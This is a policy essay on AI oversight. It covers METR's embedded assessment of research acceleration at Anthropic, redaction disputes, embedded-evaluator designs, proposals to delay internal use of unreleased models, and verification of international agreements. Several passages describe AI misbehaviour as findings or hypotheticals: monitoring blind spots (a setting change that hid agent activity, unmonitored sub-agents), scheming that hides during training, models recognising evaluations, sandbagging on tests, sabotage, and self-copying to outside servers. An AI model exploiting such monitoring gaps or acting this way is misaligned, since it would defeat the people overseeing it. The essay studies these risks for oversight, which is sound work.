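Any exemption for small trials also gives companies a reason to make their trials look small. Ten teams could each run a model under the limit while the company as a whole relied on it every day. The limit would therefore have to apply to total use across the company, which requires the kind of central log Anthropic says it plans to build.

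## Outside evaluators inside the company: METR at Anthropic in 2026

A company's central log is useful to outsiders only if one of them can read it. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study internal records for eleven weeks, and the results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

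Researchers call this kind of visit an embedded assessment. Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, so they can examine a model whether or not the company releases it. No law required this visit. Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

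### What METR could examine

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

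An evaluator who checks a model before release usually sees much less. For its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores and questionnaire answers from Anthropic and an interview with one employee. It also had ten working days of remote access to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

The data on unreleased models covered work that pre-release checks can miss entirely. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

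*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Much of METR's evidence therefore consisted of figures that Anthropic had collected and handed over.

### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that a model from 2024 can be compared with one from 2026. A single benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and newer models are often tested on different benchmarks from older ones.

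METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, the scores would rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices about how to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
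| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval reflects statistical uncertainty in METR's main analysis. The range below it in the table shows how the estimate varies with the choice of analysis, and its lower end is close to no acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its older models' scores, which would make its recent gains look too large and would be a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend may be the better guide.

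Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that, judging by public models alone, Anthropic's progress could have jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He says the newer internal models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator who saw only the models on sale could reasonably have concluded that there was no lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress.

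### How much of the change is due to AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On that estimate, if Anthropic has doubled its pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without the added help.

METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its staff also disagreed on some points. However, Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

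The larger doubt is whether benchmarks reflect progress on work that is hard to grade. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or another model can grade. Tests can show whether a program works, but a decision about which research to pursue is harder to grade. Anthropic could be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks and much more slowly at choosing what to research.

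METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that was holding progress back. If that is right, the acceleration could continue. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have little basis for judging METR's most important conclusion about the future.

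### What Anthropic redacted

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help rival developers move faster.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the table was difficult to write, because describing some of the missing evidence clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect.

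These redactions mattered more than those in METR's earlier work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. That report assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control. Rivals would be much more interested in evidence about how fast a company's research is going and why, so an evaluator who investigates automated AI research should expect heavier redaction.

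Anthropic's reason deserves some weight even from people who care only about safety, because if the evidence explained how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help every other developer do the same. This concern applies less to showing the evidence to a few officials in confidence.

### The public and private versions of the August report

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered the period up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

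The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By METR's calculation, one leading indicator in the same document pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

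The figure matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

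"Twice as fast" can refer to two comparisons, however. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace. If the company now moves at twice its earlier pace, and would move at 1.2 times that pace without the added AI, the added AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, because AI was already helping before October 2025. Anthropic could therefore defend its August sentence, although METR had read the private figures and still found the public account too low.

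A summary can thus be accurate and still omit the fact a regulator most needs. California could penalise such a summary only if it were materially false or misleading, and "Not yet by a factor of 2" might well be neither.

### GovAI's design for embedded assessments

GovAI published the most detailed design for such visits in September, while METR was still at Anthropic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that developers start hosting evaluators now and that the evaluators examine at least three subjects.

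Evaluators would check whether the company's monitoring covers what its internal agents do, catches harmful behaviour and alerts someone in time. They would test whether agents can escape their restrictions or gain permissions they should not have. They would examine whether models behave as intended throughout training and use, and whether current methods will keep working on more capable models.

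During METR's first embedded assessment, a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee discovered that changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, so the monitoring system no longer covered it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The exercise also revealed that when an agent delegated work to other agents, those agents were not monitored, a flaw Anthropic fixed within a day. Charnock and colleagues also point to a gap at OpenAI, where the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running during the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

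Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, including to internal systems, staff and documents. If they asked for more, the company would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to use all of these sources because each can expose errors in the others. For example, an engineer may know that a written procedure is out of date, and a live test can show that the engineer is also wrong.

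Charnock and colleagues also recommend that the evaluators stay permanently. American nuclear plants have at least two resident federal inspectors each, and bank examiners work continuously inside the largest American banks. A frontier developer changes its internal models and their permissions far more often than a power plant changes its reactor, so a finding from March may be out of date by May. They would accept regular visits without a fixed end date until permanent assessments are feasible, with extra visits after serious incidents or major changes.

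Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, including their evidence and any recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. For each recommendation, the company would publish its plans or its reasons for rejecting it.

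Serious problems would go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government, but they would add this later because companies might refuse it while the visits remain voluntary.

### Gaps in the design

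Limiting a company's right to redact would probably not have changed much in November. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits with Amodei's proposal, which would still let a company redact commercially sensitive information. Details of what makes Anthropic's research faster are commercially sensitive by almost any definition. Such limits would stop a company from hiding embarrassing findings, but METR could already publish its main conclusions. Readers lacked the evidence behind those conclusions, and the more practical remedy is to let someone besides the evaluator read it.

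The three minimum subjects also leave out the speed of research, which METR spent eleven weeks on. An evaluator who covered only those three could report that Anthropic's agents were well monitored, properly restricted and well behaved, without mentioning that research had doubled in speed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could later verify limits on the use of AI to accelerate AI development, if companies agree to any. But governments would need a measurement of research speed before they could sensibly set a limit, so research speed belongs among the minimum subjects.

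Capacity is another difficulty. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face intrusion at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, which used about $400,000 of computing credits, and the agents were often unreliable. Permanent teams at several companies would need many more skilled people than the few organisations now doing this work can supply.

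### Apollo's case for looking during training

Apollo Research gives another argument for putting evaluators inside the company, and Charnock and colleagues adopt it. Scheming may increase during training and then disappear from view, because the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Someone who tests only the finished model may miss a problem that a checkpoint from the middle of training would have shown.

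There is some evidence of this kind of change. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though recognising a test is not itself scheming.

Apollo expects such access to be a fairly small burden on developers. A company can let evaluators query a checkpoint just as they would a finished model, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying it. Evaluators could also inspect a random sample of the exercises used in training, since this material is valuable to competitors mainly in bulk. As a first step, evaluators could write the tests and let the company run them.

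That first step is easy to take because it requires little trust, but it also gives little assurance, because the company would choose which checkpoints to test and report the results itself. The main value of this step would be to show that the tests work before evaluators ask for direct access.

Early evaluation matters even more for an automated AI researcher than for a chatbot, because the company may start using a checkpoint before training ends.

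### A foreign request for the evidence

Lawmakers outside the United States have already sought METR's full findings. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report or an explanation of each redaction. The committee had earlier invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give evidence on AI security.

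Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, wrote to the committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not hand over the full report or the missing evidence. White conceded that this would make it hard for outsiders to check METR's work.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence.

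Byrne's distinction is sound, though a committee of politicians may not be the best recipient. Its members would need technical help to interpret the evidence, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic and has staff who could judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. It could read the report at Anthropic's London office without taking a copy, then tell the committee whether it agreed. Anthropic would still have to consent, since a British committee has little practical power over documents held in San Francisco.

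### Who picks the evaluator

Anthropic chose METR, and Amodei has publicly named it as a suitable evaluator. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. It does accept free use of the models, which it needs for its work.

METR's record is reassuring on this point. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the report's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later, and METR again published criticism. But a company that disliked such criticism could choose a less critical evaluator next time, and outsiders might not know why.

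Two existing rules require outside evaluators whether or not a company would have invited them. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its law. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators take part in testing their models. In both cases the company normally still does the hiring, and the rules don't specify whom it must hire.

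AI evaluations could borrow a compromise from nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes its own inspectors and each state must consent to the individuals who will visit. Several governments could agree on a list of qualified evaluators. A company could reject an evaluator with ties to a rival, but it could not limit the choice to people it liked. Evaluators would also have to wait before taking a job with the company they had assessed or one of its competitors, as some American bank examiners must.

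### Whether foreign governments would trust METR

American allies have reasons to trust METR. It works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Its staff understand AI companies better than most governments do, and it makes clear in its public reports when missing evidence matters.

But METR is based in California and subject to American law. If Washington placed export controls on an unreleased model, METR could need a licence before giving a foreign official the controlled technology behind its findings. An ally might then receive a conclusion filtered first by the company and then by the US government. METR discloses whether redactions affect its findings, but this would help only if it could also disclose redactions that the government required.

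The Chinese government would have much less reason to rely on an American nonprofit's account of an American company, particularly if the evidence were secret. The US government would probably be just as reluctant to rely on a Chinese evaluator's account of a Chinese company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support, but no Chinese company has made a public commitment so far.

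The least demanding way for national AI institutes to take part is to read the full report, as Britain's institute could with METR's. They could also help choose the questions. A British official might have asked METR to investigate whether Anthropic could slow its automated research if it needed to, a separate question from how fast the research was going.

An institute could go further and lend a staff member to the evaluation team. That person would see the original evidence and could warn their own government if the published account left out something serious. Anthropic would worry about its secrets, and the United States might object to a foreign government employee working inside one of its most important companies. Company laptops, supervised access and a ban on taking notes away would reduce the risk of leaks, but only an arrangement between governments could resolve the American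 objection.

In return, Britain could offer access to Google DeepMind, which is based in London. An American official could join a team there while a British official joined one at Anthropic or OpenAI. Each government would then have a reason to protect the other's secrets. Such an exchange would be easiest among allies, and countries with no frontier developer would have less to offer.

Those countries could still receive the results if the assessment agreement named more than one government. Charnock and colleagues propose that the agreement specify which public body receives the most serious concerns, and their design does not limit this to a body in the developer's home country. If evaluators found that an internal agent had copied itself onto servers in Portugal, the agreement could require them to warn the Portuguese government as well as the US government.

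## Proposals to delay or bar the use of unreleased models for AI research

An embedded evaluator can warn a government about an unreleased model, but the company can usually keep using it. Three proposals from 2026 would restrict that use directly. Anna Wang would make developers wait a set number of days before putting a new checkpoint to work. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would allow AI research only with models at least nine months old. Jacob Brinton would allow it only with models the public can already use. All three proposals are online essays, not draft laws, but Anthropic has promised to try a short version of Wang's waiting period.

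### A waiting period for each checkpoint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a waiting period ends. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so a developer can register a model without handing it over.

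Under Wang's proposal, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training, files a hash for each one it may want to use, tests that checkpoint for the required time and then gives it to staff. Training can continue during testing, because Wang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. A stricter version would also stop the developer from training the next checkpoint. Wang rejects this version because developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate unused during the delay.

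Under Wang's rule, a legislature would initially set the wait at ten days and might raise it to 90, because some faults appear only when models work for long periods, keep memories or operate in large groups. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports a longer wait, since the model's most concerning behaviours emerged only after the 24-hour review. But they emerged in ordinary internal use, which the rule would forbid during the wait, so extra days of testing would help only if the tests resembled real work.

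The rule covers a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A minimum capability level exempts harmless models, and a developer that wrongly says a model isn't covered faces a penalty. Comparing checkpoints with the last model to complete a wait addresses part of the problem that Kwon and Casper found in the state laws, where a model can change a great deal through small steps. Suppose that last model scored 150 on some index, and "substantially" means three points. Updates scoring 151 and 152 are not covered, but one scoring 153 is, even though it is only one point better than the previous update.

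In an emergency, the auditor could let a company use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. The standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. Wang gives the example of a developer whose harmful model is already causing damage and who has just trained a patched model that could counter it.

A company could limit the disruption from the wait by filing hashes often. If it filed one every day, its staff could always use a checkpoint from ten days earlier, so the rule would keep them ten days behind but would not stop their work.

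Lifland quotes a proposal by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Lifland describes the 14-day wait as an experiment.

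### Models at least nine months old

One proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The post describes its proposals as tentative and the product of less than a week's work. It was published a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to control the pace of automated AI research.

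The rule would delay the point when a model doing research could sabotage the work or pass its own goals to its successor. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it. Outsiders would then have months to learn what a model can do before it starts designing its successors.

The rule's effect also depends on how fast AI is improving. It slows research a lot if models are improving very quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind the newest ones, but only slightly if nine months of progress makes little difference. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI research will accelerate, since they would expect it to slow research only slightly.

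To enforce the rule, auditors would look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as conducting or assisting AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. Many cases would be borderline, such as a model that repairs a data-processing program used by both the billing department and the team that trains models.

### Released models only

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton doesn't expect this to slow AI enough by itself, but argues that the rule is clear, does little damage to companies' revenue and lets the United States keep its lead over China. The rule would also let the public see the models that are doing the research.

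Brinton measured the current gap using a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic. For each day from late February to late September 2026, he compared the capabilities available inside the company with those available to the public. On average, the internal models led by about five points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average rises to 5.4 when Brinton accounts for the weeks when Fable was withdrawn, and another way of counting gives 4.5.

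Converting a lead in points into months requires a rate of progress. A five-point lead is five months of progress at one point a month, but two and a half months at two points a month. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, so five points now represent about half as many months as they once did.

Anthropic first deployed Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a companion site to the AI Futures Project's blog. The public first got access to a version of it, Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks later.

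These figures come from one company over seven months, and other developers' gaps may differ. They may also understate Anthropic's gap, because METR's chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, and a small research team might have had it earlier.

### One model under the three rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model, here called Heron, on 1 April 2027 and files its hash the same day. Heron is far more capable than anything the company has used before, and the company plans to release it on 1 July. The table gives the first date each rule would allow each use.

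| Use inside the company | Ten-day wait | Nine-month rule | Released models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Heron for safety | 1 April | 1 April, if the rule exempts testing | 1 April, if testing doesn't count as research use |
| Drafting contracts for the legal department | 11 April | 1 April | 1 April |
| Writing training code for Heron's successor | 11 April | 1 January 2028 | 1 July |
| Writing that code if the company never releases Heron | 11 April | 1 January 2028 | Never |

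Wang's rule is the only one that would keep Heron out of the legal department, because it restricts all internal use, while the others restrict only AI research. It also imposes by far the shortest delay. After a ten-day delay, Heron could spend almost three months working on its successor before Heron's public release. A 90-day delay would end on 30 June, the day before the release.

Under the nine-month rule, customers would have Heron for six months before the company's own researchers could use it. A company that kept Heron secret could still use it for research from January, so the rule delays secret research without requiring the company to make anything public. Only Brinton's rule would permanently bar the use of an unreleased model for research.

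### Pressure to release

Tying research use to release gives a company a reason to release a model that it would otherwise hold back. On 30 November, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Under Brinton's rule, the pause would also have barred Anthropic's researchers from using the new models, giving them a strong reason to argue against it.

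The title of Brinton's essay gives the obvious reply that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building other models. *Beware delaying public deployment* supports this by arguing that checking a successor at its release is too late if the earlier model has already passed bad goals to it. The essay recommends releasing models before using them for internal research, at least when they can fully or nearly automate that research.

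Some models could be more dangerous if released to the public than if used only inside the company. One of thousands of customers might try to make a biological weapon, whereas a company can closely monitor a few hundred employees. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers the risk of catastrophic misuse from models like Mythos quite low as of mid-2026, but accepts that later models may involve a real trade-off. It also admits that release speeds up AI research elsewhere, because other developers can use a released model for their own work or distil it. Safeguards that block such use would reduce this effect.

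The nine-month rule handles a dangerous model better than a release rule does, because the company can let the nine months pass without releasing the model. A release rule would also need to define what counts as a public release. Otherwise a company could comply by setting a price so high, such as $10,000 a question, that nobody uses the model.

Under a release rule, officials who blocked a model's release would also block its use in research. The June letter to Anthropic left American staff legally free to use the withdrawn models, but under Brinton's rule they would have had to stop using them for research. Governments' existing powers over release would therefore cover some work inside the laboratory, and using those powers badly would have much larger consequences.

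### Changing models and safety research

The nine-month rule depends on when a model finished training, but companies keep training models after they start using them. If Heron's engineers saved a useful checkpoint on 1 March and kept training, they could argue that the March version had finished training that day and was available from 1 December. If they retrained the final model slightly every night, a strict reading of the rule would restart the nine months each time.

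*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) mentions a version of the delay based on a model's capability instead of its date. Companies could use any model no more capable than the ones they had trained a set number of months before. A nightly update would then matter only if it made the model substantially better. This requires trustworthy measurements, and a company could train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks and by having AI systems review the company's work for signs of such training.

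Under Wang's rule, by contrast, even a trivial fix to a covered model would create a new checkpoint with its own ten-day wait, because hashes distinguish every version. Wang notes that the period could instead start with an earlier checkpoint that is sufficiently similar to the one in use. This would spare companies many pointless waits, but an auditor would have to decide which checkpoints are similar enough.

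Safety researchers may need the newest model more than anyone, since they cannot study its faults in an older one. Wang's rule allows safety testing from the first day, but using Heron to write software for studying another model would be safety research that goes beyond testing Heron. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

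Evasion is a serious worry because much research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests setting aside part of a company's computing power for safety work and requiring the company to publish the results and most of the code. A company would gain little by secretly using that computing power for capabilities research, since its competitors would benefit too. However, companies would keep their best production code out of those experiments, which might make the safety research less relevant to their actual models.

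### How much time a delay buys

A waiting period for new models slows research by less than its length might suggest, because staff keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait before staff use each new model would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

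Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate and those of Gould and Bostock rest on the same forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other. They suggest that a ten-day wait is useful mainly for testing models and practising the procedure.

Limiting computing power might slow research more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that holding capabilities research to 15 per cent of a company's computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year. Lifland and Dean consider such caps about as good as delays or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect later, when new models are much better than old ones.

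A country that slows its own companies may lose ground to one that doesn't. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so slower American progress would slow China as well. The United States could also speed up again if China got too close.

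*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, an advantage that becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research. That advantage could shrink if export controls on chips fail. These arguments suggest the United States could accept a delay of several months, but the AI Futures Project itself expects domestic rules to gain at most about a year, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement. The arguments also don't apply to a smaller country. If Britain imposed a nine-month rule on Google DeepMind alone, the company could move the work to California.

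### What another country could check

Other countries could easily check half of Brinton's rule, because anyone can see when a company releases a model. They could not see which models its researchers were using.

Wang's register of hashes would give foreign governments somewhat more information. A hash reveals nothing about how a model works, so an auditor could share the register with them at little risk, although the filing dates would show how often the company produced new models. Officials would learn from the register that a covered model existed, which they don't know in the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe. If inspectors later found a model running on the company's servers, they could compute its hash and look up when its waiting period had begun.

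A filed hash proves that a particular file existed by a particular date, but not that researchers used that file, or that they weren't also using a newer model the company had never registered. To check that, an auditor would need records of what the company's chips were doing. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each job on their chips. When staff use a model, the log would show which model, when it ran, whose account started it and which research jobs it launched. An auditor could then compare those entries with the filing dates.

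Logs that look complete could still have gaps. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could run a forbidden model on chips the auditor didn't know about. It could also do the research with a model it officially runs for customers and then bring the results back inside, or use another developer's model. To check that a company is observing a delay, an auditor would therefore have to account for all of the company's computing power, including whatever it rents.

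The US government could appoint auditors to do this at American companies. China would not trust their findings unless it had agreed to the choice of auditors, and would probably want evidence it could test itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system in which rival governments would receive hashed records of the work done in each other's data centres and check random samples. The paper does not address data centres that the other side doesn't know about.

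## Draft international agreements and how internal AI research could be verified

Limits on the use of unreleased models would bind only American companies unless other countries accepted them, and the United States and China would each want evidence that the other was complying. One group of researchers has drafted an international agreement that would apply inside AI companies whether or not they release anything. Others have studied how governments could check compliance. An inspector with enough access has a fair chance of noticing a large training run, but would find it much harder to notice that a company is using one of its existing models for AI research.

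### An agreement triggered by training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The halt could last decades. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and each could run its own checks on the other.

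The draft sorts new training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, with these figures as examples:

- **Above 10^24 operations**, nobody may train a model.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24**, a developer needs the coalition's approval and has to accept monitoring.
- **Below 10^22**, anyone may train freely.

These limits are low. The upper one is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

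To stop anyone from training AI in secret, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and ban large groups of chips outside monitored facilities. The suggested maximum for an unmonitored group is 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or the equivalent.

Under these limits, inspectors could leave small owners alone, but they would have to know what a large site was doing every day. If an H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10^24 in about seven hours.

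Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms produce more capable AI with the same chips. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes cheating easier to hide, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

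These duties apply whether or not a model is released. A company in Hangzhou that trained a model with 10^25 operations and deleted it the next day without showing it to anyone would still have broken the agreement.

The draft deals less well with models that already exist. People could keep using current AI, so the chip inspectors would start by distinguishing the training of new models from inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. An automated AI researcher mostly does inference. If a company finished a powerful model the month before the agreement took effect and kept it in-house, the chip rules would let the company run it. Only the research ban would stop the company from using it to design better training methods. Governments would enforce that ban largely by talking to human researchers, and fewer of them would remain as the model took over their work.

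Scher and colleagues write that once AI can substantially automate its own development, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. They want governments to stop development before anyone trains such a model. A year later, OpenAI has its automated research intern, so governments may already need some of those measures.

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025, and again in the July 2026 conference version of their paper, that governments lacked the political will for this agreement. They proposed starting with transparency between governments and adding the limits later. Those smaller steps would also need verification, as would an international agreement on waiting periods or disclosure.

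### What chips, inspectors and whistleblowers can reveal

A company under inspection would declare what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say the verifier must then confirm that the declared work is what the company says it is and that there is no undeclared work. Undeclared work might run in a known data centre, on chips the company reports as idle or busy with something else, or in a data centre that nobody has reported.

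Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Three use equipment:

- **Security features in the chips** can record traces of what the chips run.
- **Network taps** intercept the data that chips send one another, and the verifier compares it with the declared job.
- **Analog sensors** measure physical quantities such as power use, which indicate how hard the chips are working.

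The other three layers use people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

Sensors are most useful in combination with re-running, which means repeating parts of a declared computation to check them. Suppose a company declares that it used 5,000 chips in March to train a medical model. It gives the code, the data and a series of checkpoints to a small secure cluster that both sides trust. The cluster loads one checkpoint, repeats a short stretch of the training and compares its result with the next checkpoint. If the two match, the company probably did that stretch as declared. The verifier can check a long run by repeating a few random stretches, and the cluster only has to report whether they matched.

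Re-running a company's declared jobs confirms them but cannot reveal jobs the company left off its list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting" as a way to address this gap. The verifier subtracts the chip-hours used by confirmed jobs from the total the company's chips could have provided over the same period. If too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run, the company passes.

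Inspectors on site can count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They can also watch engineers test a model, but may struggle to confirm they are seeing the real code. A whistleblower can reveal the purpose of the work, which no sensor can detect. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, so a project with six trusted staff and thousands of AI agents would be hard to expose this way.

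Verification equipment is much less ready than human inspectors. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until they improve substantially. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, physical inspections could begin almost immediately if countries allowed them.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
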